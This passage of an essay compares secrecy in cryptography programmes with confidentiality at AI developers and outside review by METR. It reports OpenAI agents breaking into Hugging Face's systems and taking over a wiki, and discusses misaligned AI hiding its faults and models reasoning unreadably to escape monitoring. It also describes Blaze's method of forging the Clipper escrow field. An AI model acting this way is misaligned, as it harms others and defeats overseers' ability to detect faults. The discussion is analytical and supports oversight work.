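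The open inventors had the same slow computers and no proof either, but they also had readers with different problems. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside government used cryptography in 1973, and that he did not foresee where technology would go. Once the methods were published, people who needed them could use them, and they later became the basis of secure payment on the internet. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The American government's profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, credits Diffie with introducing that idea, and Ellis's history describes no equivalent at GCHQ. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, when Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" and would say nothing else about the secret.

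Others found the methods so soon that the original secrecy delayed public knowledge of them by a few years at most. The purpose of the next twenty years of secrecy is less clear. According to Singh, GCHQ was about to publish in 1987 but became more cautious after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. Cocks says the agency finally released the work because he was due to give a talk on public-key cryptography and expected awkward questions about its history. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, dates the release to 1 December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had found the methods independently.

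### The hidden strength of DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is stronger evidence that people working in secret can be far ahead. IBM developed the cipher around 1974, after a banking customer asked for a way to protect messages to its cash machines. The US government made it a national standard in 1977. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. The NSA had advised on it, so many people suspected a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness.

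Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, eventually gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). He revealed that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference changes through the cipher. DES combines the key with both messages in the same way, so the key cancels out of the difference. The cipher relies for protection on eight look-up tables, which should turn any given difference into many others unpredictably. If a table produces one outcome too often, the attacker can follow a likely pattern of differences through the cipher and deduce parts of the key.

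IBM chose its tables to prevent this. For any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs may produce the same output difference. The team also arranged the connections between tables so that every pattern had to pass through many of them. Even the best pattern for an attacker survives two of the cipher's sixteen rounds only about once in 234 attempts. It has to survive twelve rounds, so the odds are one in 234⁶, or about 160 trillion. After rediscovering the attack, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir calculated that they would need about that many messages, all of which the attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt.

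Differential cryptanalysis did not appear in the open literature until about 1990, sixteen years after IBM knew of it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have given other countries a tool that worked against many ciphers. Secrecy protected that advantage for a long time, but it also left other designers unaware of the danger. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, write that the ciphers designed since DES rested on ad hoc arguments with no theory behind them. The attack worked against several, including one from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Those weak ciphers were bad for their users, though an agency that reads foreign messages would probably count them as a benefit.

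Secrecy also made a good design look suspicious. In 1976 Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of IBM's rules from the published tables, but IBM was withholding the explanation that would have reassured people. The NSA had not earned complete trust either, because it had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which weakened the cipher by leaving an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try, although everyone could see this weakness.

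One of the IBM team's design rules gave DES only some protection against linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith's paper appeared. The attack needs less text and works with any messages the attacker can collect. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule would have been more useful but, as far as he could remember, was not among the team's criteria.

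### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. The chip used a new, secret NSA cipher called Skipjack and gave the police a way to listen, known as key escrow. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies would each hold one share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could take the serial number to the two agencies, combine their shares and decrypt the call.

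Skipjack had to stay secret partly because anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that used it without the LEAF. But the public had little reason to trust a cipher it could not see, so the government invited eleven outside experts to obtain clearances and inspect it. Five accepted, and after about five weeks they concluded in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack and that trying every key would remain impractical for 30 to 40 years.

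The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years, so they mainly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, then ran some tests of their own. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year, and the agency had included less experienced people who did not share the experts' habits. The five reviewers were cleared outsiders, but they were not quite as detached as the JASON scientists who assessed weapons work. One was working on AT&T's telephone device, another already knew some of the NSA's secret ciphers, and a third, Walter Tuchman, had been on the IBM team that developed DES. Such people could judge the NSA's methods well but may also have been inclined to trust them.

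The President had asked only for an assessment of the cipher. The reviewers wanted to cover the whole system, and NSA staff briefed them on the LEAF. But parts of the escrow scheme were still being designed, so the reviewers left the wider review for a later report.

Matt Blaze, who was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Labs, then studied the part they had put off. He had no access to Skipjack's design or the classified details of the LEAF. But after he and a colleague posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a closely related chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found.

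Blaze investigated how the chips forced people to send the LEAF. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a LEAF. It could not check the serial number or the locked key inside, because it did not have the sender's permanent key. Blaze's experiments showed that it relied entirely on a checksum, a 16-bit number calculated partly from the key for the call. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, a user trying to evade surveillance could feed random strings into their own chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts, and then send that string as the LEAF. The receiving chip would accept it too, giving both users the full protection of Skipjack while the police recovered nothing useful.

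A 32-bit checksum would have made the search 65,536 times longer. The designers may have had no room for one, since the serial number, the encrypted key and the checksum together filled two of Skipjack's 64-bit blocks. Haste could explain the flaw as well as secrecy does. The government's standards agency insisted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) that the scheme had met its basic objective of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. AT&T pointed out that users could not access the LEAF on its telephone device, though they could on Blaze's card. Both replies are reasonable for ordinary customers, but much less so for a criminal willing to build equipment. Blaze's attack also weakened one reason for keeping Skipjack secret, because it let people use the cipher without escrow even if they didn't know how it worked.

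Some AT&T executives could not understand why a researcher would publish a flaw in a system the company was selling. Blaze's managers at Bell Labs backed him anyway, unlike the director of Livermore, who had discouraged Woodruff from sending even a classified letter. Clipper soon failed, though Blaze thinks it would have failed even if he had not published the flaw. It required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and its store of keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves.

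### Skipjack in public

The government released Skipjack on 24 June 1998. A day later, after several hours of analysis, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues could break a version with 16 of its 32 rounds, and they suggested that the cipher might not have a generous margin of safety (*Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). Biham, Biryukov and Shamir attacked 31 rounds by looking for differences that can never occur and discarding every key that would produce them (*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, 2005). This attack was only about four times faster than trying all the keys, and it did not work against the full cipher.

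As far as these attacks showed, the 1993 reviewers had therefore been right about shortcuts. It is hard to tell whether the NSA knew exactly how many rounds Skipjack needed or was slightly lucky, but a small change could make the cipher much weaker. When the researchers removed three of its 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits, they could break it in seconds on a personal computer. In 2016 a draft government guideline stopped approving Skipjack. Schneier (2016), in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, saw nothing sinister in this, because faster computers had made an 80-bit key too short.

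Publishing Skipjack let outsiders check the NSA's work, and it also gave other designers a new way to test their own ciphers. Biham and his colleagues applied the technique they had used on Skipjack to IDEA and Khufu, and improved on the best known attacks against both. A confidential review could have confirmed that Skipjack was sound, but it could not have given other designers this test.

### What insiders were not looking for

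Ellis argued that cryptographers working in closed communities have enough professional contact to ensure quality. On the strength of ciphers, the record mostly supports him. The NSA had many people who understood that question, and it paid some of them to attack their colleagues' work. (The record covers only what governments chose to release, so worse ciphers may still be secret, and so may better ones.)

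Clipper had to resist its own users as well as eavesdroppers, whereas soldiers using a military cipher want it to work as intended. This less familiar requirement may be why a system with such a carefully tested cipher had such a weak checksum, although someone inside the program may have noticed the problem and accepted the risk. Blaze needed no secret knowledge to find the weakness, only a chip, an interest in how people might cheat, and permission to publish.

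GCHQ had more difficulty keeping up with outside research. Cocks learned that others had rediscovered his method when he happened to read about it in *Scientific American*. He thought GCHQ better than a university in one respect, because its staff were not competing for credit and would tell a seminar about ideas they could not get to work. But he found there was never enough time to follow academic research. As chief mathematician he pressed for closer links with universities, and he later set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on projects directed by GCHQ. If such an arrangement had existed in 1970, Ellis might have had a number theorist's help sooner, without waiting for Cocks to leave his doctorate and join GCHQ.

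## Confidential research inside AI organisations

AI developers keep much of their research confidential, but most are private organisations that enforce their own rules without a government classification system. The rules also apply to their safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, ran an unusually well-documented experiment in secret safety research. It failed, probably more because the problem was very hard than because of the secrecy. At the large companies, staff have described slower collaboration, withheld results and confusion about what they may share. Much of that evidence comes from anonymous employees or people who had just lost their jobs.

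### What the organisations protect

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the research or paying for the training, so a company has good reason to let very few people copy them. This restriction need not hinder research much, because people can query and test the model on the company's own computers.

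Companies also protect their training methods. Rivals that learn of a method can use it, but they may well discover it on their own, as groups in three countries did with the neutron measurements of 1939. Delaying publication will often protect most of a company's lead, so permanent secrecy is harder to justify.

Some safety findings are dangerous in themselves. A criminal could use a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, so it makes sense for the researcher to tell the developer first and publish after the repair. An insight into how AI systems learn is harder to handle, because it might make them both safer and more capable. No repair will make it harmless, so the organisation has to decide whom to trust with it.

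Other results are just embarrassing, such as a test in which a competitor's model did better. Hiding them protects sales but does not make anyone safer. The American government forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment, but a company that hides results for that reason can usually give a more respectable one.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2017 it began looking for a way to build AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the training methods behind nearly all modern systems. The next year, in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would make AI safer.

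One reason was that insights into alignment might also speed up the development of powerful AI. MIRI compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it helped people invent programs that can. MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble.

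MIRI also expected secrecy to improve its research. Its staff had noticed that they avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything confidential. MIRI also expected them to save time by no longer explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who it thought had little use for them. Few organisations have argued so directly that secrecy makes researchers more creative. The evidence was the researchers' own impression of how well they were thinking, which may not match the quality of their work.

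The policy was meant to make it easier to share ideas inside MIRI. Researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues without first deciding whether it was dangerous, which they would now have to do only before sharing it outside MIRI. Oppenheimer's scientists had agreed to a roughly similar arrangement at Los Alamos.

MIRI had previously been less open internally. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when researchers were told not to ask one another about their work, in case someone had to admit to having a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. As in Groves's system, this depended on a busy manager noticing that two pieces of work were related. Taylor learned almost nothing about the secret projects.

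She also describes pressure not to publish an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, and says she came to fear that ordinary acts such as writing a blog post might endanger the world. She believes this atmosphere contributed to her severe mental health crisis in 2017. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she reports that the writer Scott Alexander attributed her problems to another person's influence. Her account is good evidence that the rules distressed her, but it cannot establish what caused her illness or how many of her colleagues felt the same.

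MIRI expected the 2018 policy to make it substantially harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, and get useful criticism from outsiders. The first two problems turned out to be manageable. At the end of 2017 MIRI had set a goal of hiring about ten research staff within two years, and MIRI (2019) reported eight new hires, with a ninth due to start in February. In 2020 it had enough donor support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. However, nobody can count the people who stayed away because they could not see the work.

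Even so, its leaders lost hope in the research. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Progress had been too slow, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the ideas, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI then spent several years reconsidering its strategy.

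### Why the project failed

Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, whether the subject was too difficult, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy, but it could have contributed, because outside critics might have found a mistake in the work or the theory sooner.

Difficulty still seems the most important cause. Researchers who published everything had not solved alignment either, and MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen. MIRI was also attempting the enormous task of replacing the foundations of modern AI. It continued to publish some research on other problems but described that work as unrepresentative, so comparing its public and secret projects would not be fair.

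Secrecy may have delayed MIRI's researchers in realising that they were stuck. The best evidence comes from a later, smaller project that Thomas Kwa joined in September 2022. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023; two are forum names) records an online conversation about the project. Kwa's team, mentored by Soares, wanted to understand how advanced AI systems might think. Soares spent about four hours a day with the team for one week in every six, but withheld most of his own theories because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI.

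The team could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project's purpose was to learn to think as he did, members could not easily tell which ideas were whose. They would have needed a long conversation about where each insight came from before sharing anything, so they were reluctant to share at all, even the ideas that the rule left to their discretion.

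When the team did talk to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the team, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. This case comes close to providing the kind of evidence this subject usually lacks, because the secrecy rules discouraged the team from hearing valid objections that one member says he would have acted on. Hearing them earlier would have saved Kwa some wasted months, but it would not have solved the problem he was working on.

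Kwa now thinks the team was too cautious. The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI, but Kwa did not find the evidence for this strong enough. He suggested working in public until the results became impressive and only then going private. This would have exposed the work to criticism early, when it was most useful. But by the time a result looks impressive, outsiders may already know enough to reproduce it.

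His teammates were less critical. Jeremy Gillen considered the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and guessed that poor communication between Soares and the team had slowed it by about half. Peter Barnett thought they had often lost several months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Soares replied that he had never offered to be a proper mentor, that he had been reluctant to give the project much of his time, and that everyone had agreed to a limited arrangement as a grudging experiment.

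Several of these problems would have existed even without secrecy. The team was inexperienced, its mentor was rarely available, and Kwa found him hard to understand or disagree with. But secrecy made each problem worse, because the inexperienced team needed more advice and could not freely look for it elsewhere. Confidentiality also keeps other researchers from learning much from MIRI's unsuccessful project of 2017 to 2020. They have never seen most of it, and one of them may repeat it.

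### Compartments at OpenAI and embargoes at DeepMind

The large AI companies have more information worth stealing than MIRI did. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. The Decoder's summary of the story describes "information tenting", in which employees may work only on projects they have specific clearance for. People working on the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept its internal systems offline unless someone had approved an internet connection.

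A tent is a compartment, and tenting seems to have had the usual effects of compartmentalization. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The article includes no measure of the time lost, and people in a fast-growing company have many other reasons to complain about collaboration.

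The tents were also poorly suited to the problem that reportedly hastened them. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up its changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly trained its model on answers from ChatGPT, a technique called distillation. Anyone who uses ChatGPT can collect its answers, so separating OpenAI's own teams could not have prevented distillation. The tents would be more useful against a spy on the staff or an employee who talks too much.

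Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described rules aimed more narrowly at model weights. In May 2025 it announced that two people would have to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its network. These rules should do much less harm than a ban on discussing a project, because researchers can still talk to one another.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has restricted publication of its research. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

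One of the laboratory's current researchers could not imagine it releasing "the Transformer paper" now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and it described the design on which ChatGPT and most of its competitors depend. Google had given its rivals an extremely valuable idea, so a six-month embargo is an understandable and not very severe response.

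The other reported restrictions are harder to defend. In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers say the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Delaying a finding about a weakness might be justified while the developer fixes it, but that reason does not apply to an unflattering comparison. If the researchers are right, rules that protect a commercial lead have also kept users and other scientists from learning about faults. However, the researchers are anonymous and not neutral, since the company has rejected their papers, and outsiders cannot check whether the papers were any good.

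### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". At least some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

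Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during an investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it. Its technicians failed to do so, and she later accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she says she reported within minutes.

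Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of harmful plans. Some new designs might do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their designs secret, but they cannot agree to avoid unreadable designs without discussing them. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers and believed that senior people supported the work.

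These accounts contradict OpenAI's on the central point, and an outsider can't settle who is right because the disputed information is still confidential. Woodruff's dispute with Teller at Livermore presented the same difficulty.

The likely effect on the remaining staff is easier to judge. Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues have become afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier, and that everybody must now guess what is allowed. People who have just lost their jobs have an interest in saying this. But when a rule is unclear and breaking it means dismissal, a sensible employee will share less than the rule allows. Kwa described the same reaction at MIRI, where the penalty was much milder.

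Clear rules would avoid some of this harm without revealing more secrets. Within a few months of Los Alamos opening, Oppenheimer wrote down who could see what. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has published its internal secrecy policy, partly so that others can hold the company to it. It acknowledges that secrecy can reduce productivity. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

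The law gives such employees little protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research organisation LawAI whom Nolan quotes, explained that California protects people who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell a private group. Bullock thought this distinction was probably right. Koch, who helps AI employees speak out, regards the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). That conclusion is premature while the public does not know what the three shared, but the case shows how much control a company has over its researchers' contacts.

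### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks secrecy could be disastrous when AI systems become as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guessed that companies usually had a new AI ability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep the most powerful systems secret for longer, to avoid a public backlash and to stop competitors from catching up. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether those systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

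Kokotajlo argues that a few dozen people working in a hurry will miss things, and that the leaders who hear their warnings will want to believe they have not been taking enormous risks. The government might also hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one could leak information. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to calculate whether the first bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Those physicists could use well-tested physics, whereas nobody can yet calculate what goals an AI training process will produce.

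The faults in the Navy's torpedoes were hard to notice, but Kokotajlo expects that some misaligned AI systems would actively try to stop people from noticing and correcting their faults. He also expects that a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the system were capable enough.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought that announcing progress would make competitors race harder and cut corners on safety, but he now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects China to learn the main facts through spying whatever the American public knows, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is a fair point about governments with good spies but less convincing about smaller companies and criminal groups, and Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

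He proposes a compromise in which companies would keep the weights secret but announce what their best internal systems could do and publish a safety case, a reasoned explanation of why they think a system is safe. They would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models under close supervision. He estimates that this would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem.

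The compromise has to exclude the weights because of the number of researchers involved. If each of ten thousand people independently had a one in ten thousand chance of leaking what they knew, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. That risk would be intolerable for the weights but acceptable for the answers a model gives under supervision. As with any review, the benefit depends on how much the outsiders' assumptions differ from the insiders'.

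Some evidence since then supports him. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers found out. People outside the company learned of this safety failure because it happened on the public internet, and could not have discovered one that stayed inside OpenAI's computers.

Kokotajlo also fears that secrecy would let a small group use advanced AI to seize power. One reader replied that whoever sets the system's goals will hold that power whether or not the public is watching. The reply is a serious objection to the argument about power, but it does not affect the case for having more people look for mistakes.

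### The case for stronger security

A model's stolen weights would be more useful than most wartime secrets. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and factories before they could test one. Somebody who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, and can remove safeguards that its developer spent months adding. The developer cannot recover or repair the stolen copy.

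Companies have not always taken this danger seriously enough. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff were raising concerns about the company's security even before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI may therefore have been too lax before the 2025 complaints about tents, and some of the inconvenience was probably justified.

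Leaks can damage safety work too. OpenAI's dismissed researchers deny being the source of a news article about supposed new designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Competitors will discuss their plans frankly only if they expect the conversation to stay private. A company may also stop sharing information with its own safety team if the team cannot keep secrets.

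These arguments conflict with Kokotajlo's less than their supporters sometimes suggest, because he also wants to protect the weights. The hardest disagreement is about safety cases. A safety case detailed enough for an expert to check might show an attacker where the safeguards are weakest, but without those details it may not be worth checking.

### Differences from wartime programs

In principle, at least, the military customer of a wartime program needed to know whether the bomb or torpedo would work. An AI company also needs to know whether its model works, but it sells the model to people who may be put off by the answer. Commercial competition therefore gives managers a reason to hide faults from outsiders, even when they are willing to hear about them inside the company. Competition can also help, because each company has an incentive to look for weaknesses in its rivals' models, provided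 its own managers let it publish what it finds.

Staff also move between rivals, which would have been unthinkable in 1944. Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Balesni helped to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. Staff who move take methods and standards with them, so a good way of testing for deception can spread even if nobody publishes it. They also take commercial secrets. California, where most of the leading American companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so those companies have a strong motive to limit what each person knows.

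AI researchers can resign, find similar work within weeks and publish a letter, although they must leave out confidential details. This gives them some influence that Woodruff lacked. Apart from the other weapons laboratories, no American program was trying to recruit him by being more open to criticism, and he could not explain his objections in public. A company that wants to keep its researchers has to consider how its secrecy rules will look to people with other offers.

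The largest difference from earlier secret programs is that AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. Kokotajlo points out that such a project needs fewer people. A smaller staff makes a secret easier to keep, but it also leaves out some people who would have noticed a mistake or objected to a decision.

AI systems could make up for part of this loss. A company might let one system read every compartment's files and look for conflicts between them, like the one between the submarine's propeller and its sonar. Employees would have to learn another team's secrets only if the system found a problem. However, copies of the same model are not independent reviewers, and if the fault is in the model's own goals, the copies may also have a reason not to report it.

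## Outside review of confidential AI safety work

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine safety work that they will not publish in full. The reviewers include nonprofit evaluators, government testers and rival developers. They see some confidential material and then publish their conclusions, often without all the evidence. The fullest example is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A shorter review that METR published the same day is a clearer example of outside review catching errors, because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately.

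### METR's way into Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI models can do and how they might become dangerous. Its access to Anthropic grew over about a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the missing passages would have changed a reader's mind.

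By May 2026 METR was openly disagreeing with Anthropic. The company had issued another risk report in February, and METR wrote that the report's section on whether AI might greatly speed up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of AI. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The section also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* leaves open whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

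That October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic says its evaluators should understand how tests of AI models can mislead, should hold no shares in the company, and should not depend on it for money or operations.

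### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic announced the employee-like access nine weeks into that period, so the assessment is weak evidence of what that access will achieve.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR saw figures on training, computing power and staffing, and test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR did not ask to use those models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual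 requests.

METR's main measurement used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its best estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how difficult the tests were. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look steeper.

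After considering these results and the other evidence it had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

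In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may then show nothing useful.

The assessment corrected a mistaken impression outside Anthropic, though it did not find a mistake in the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more credible because the reviewers were not trying to confirm what they already believed.

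### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

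A reader can examine the argument from test scores by trying different assumptions and seeing how much the answer changes. Anyone can also retest the released models. But the case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models, which only people inside Anthropic can retest.

Readers must take the rest largely on trust. Some reasonable readings of the scores give an acceleration of only 1.1, so METR's firmer judgement must depend a good deal on evidence the public cannot see. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Governments would very much like to know whether this is right, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

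METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Redaction matters more when evidence is this ambiguous, because such evidence benefits most from additional readers.

Some weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had described a better standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence, she argues, would let them judge those questions for themselves and would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company. She thought METR had come close to this standard in its report on how OpenAI's agents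 broke into Hugging Face, even though it had not published its prompts or code.

The Anthropic assessment fell short of Cotra's standard, and METR more or less admitted this, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public similarly had to rely on the cleared reviewers of the Clipper chip until the government released the chip's cipher five years later. Anthropic could release the redacted details once they are too old to help a competitor, which in this industry might take only a year or two.

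### The August risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, a claim repeated in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version of the report and judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the public version understated the acceleration.

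According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

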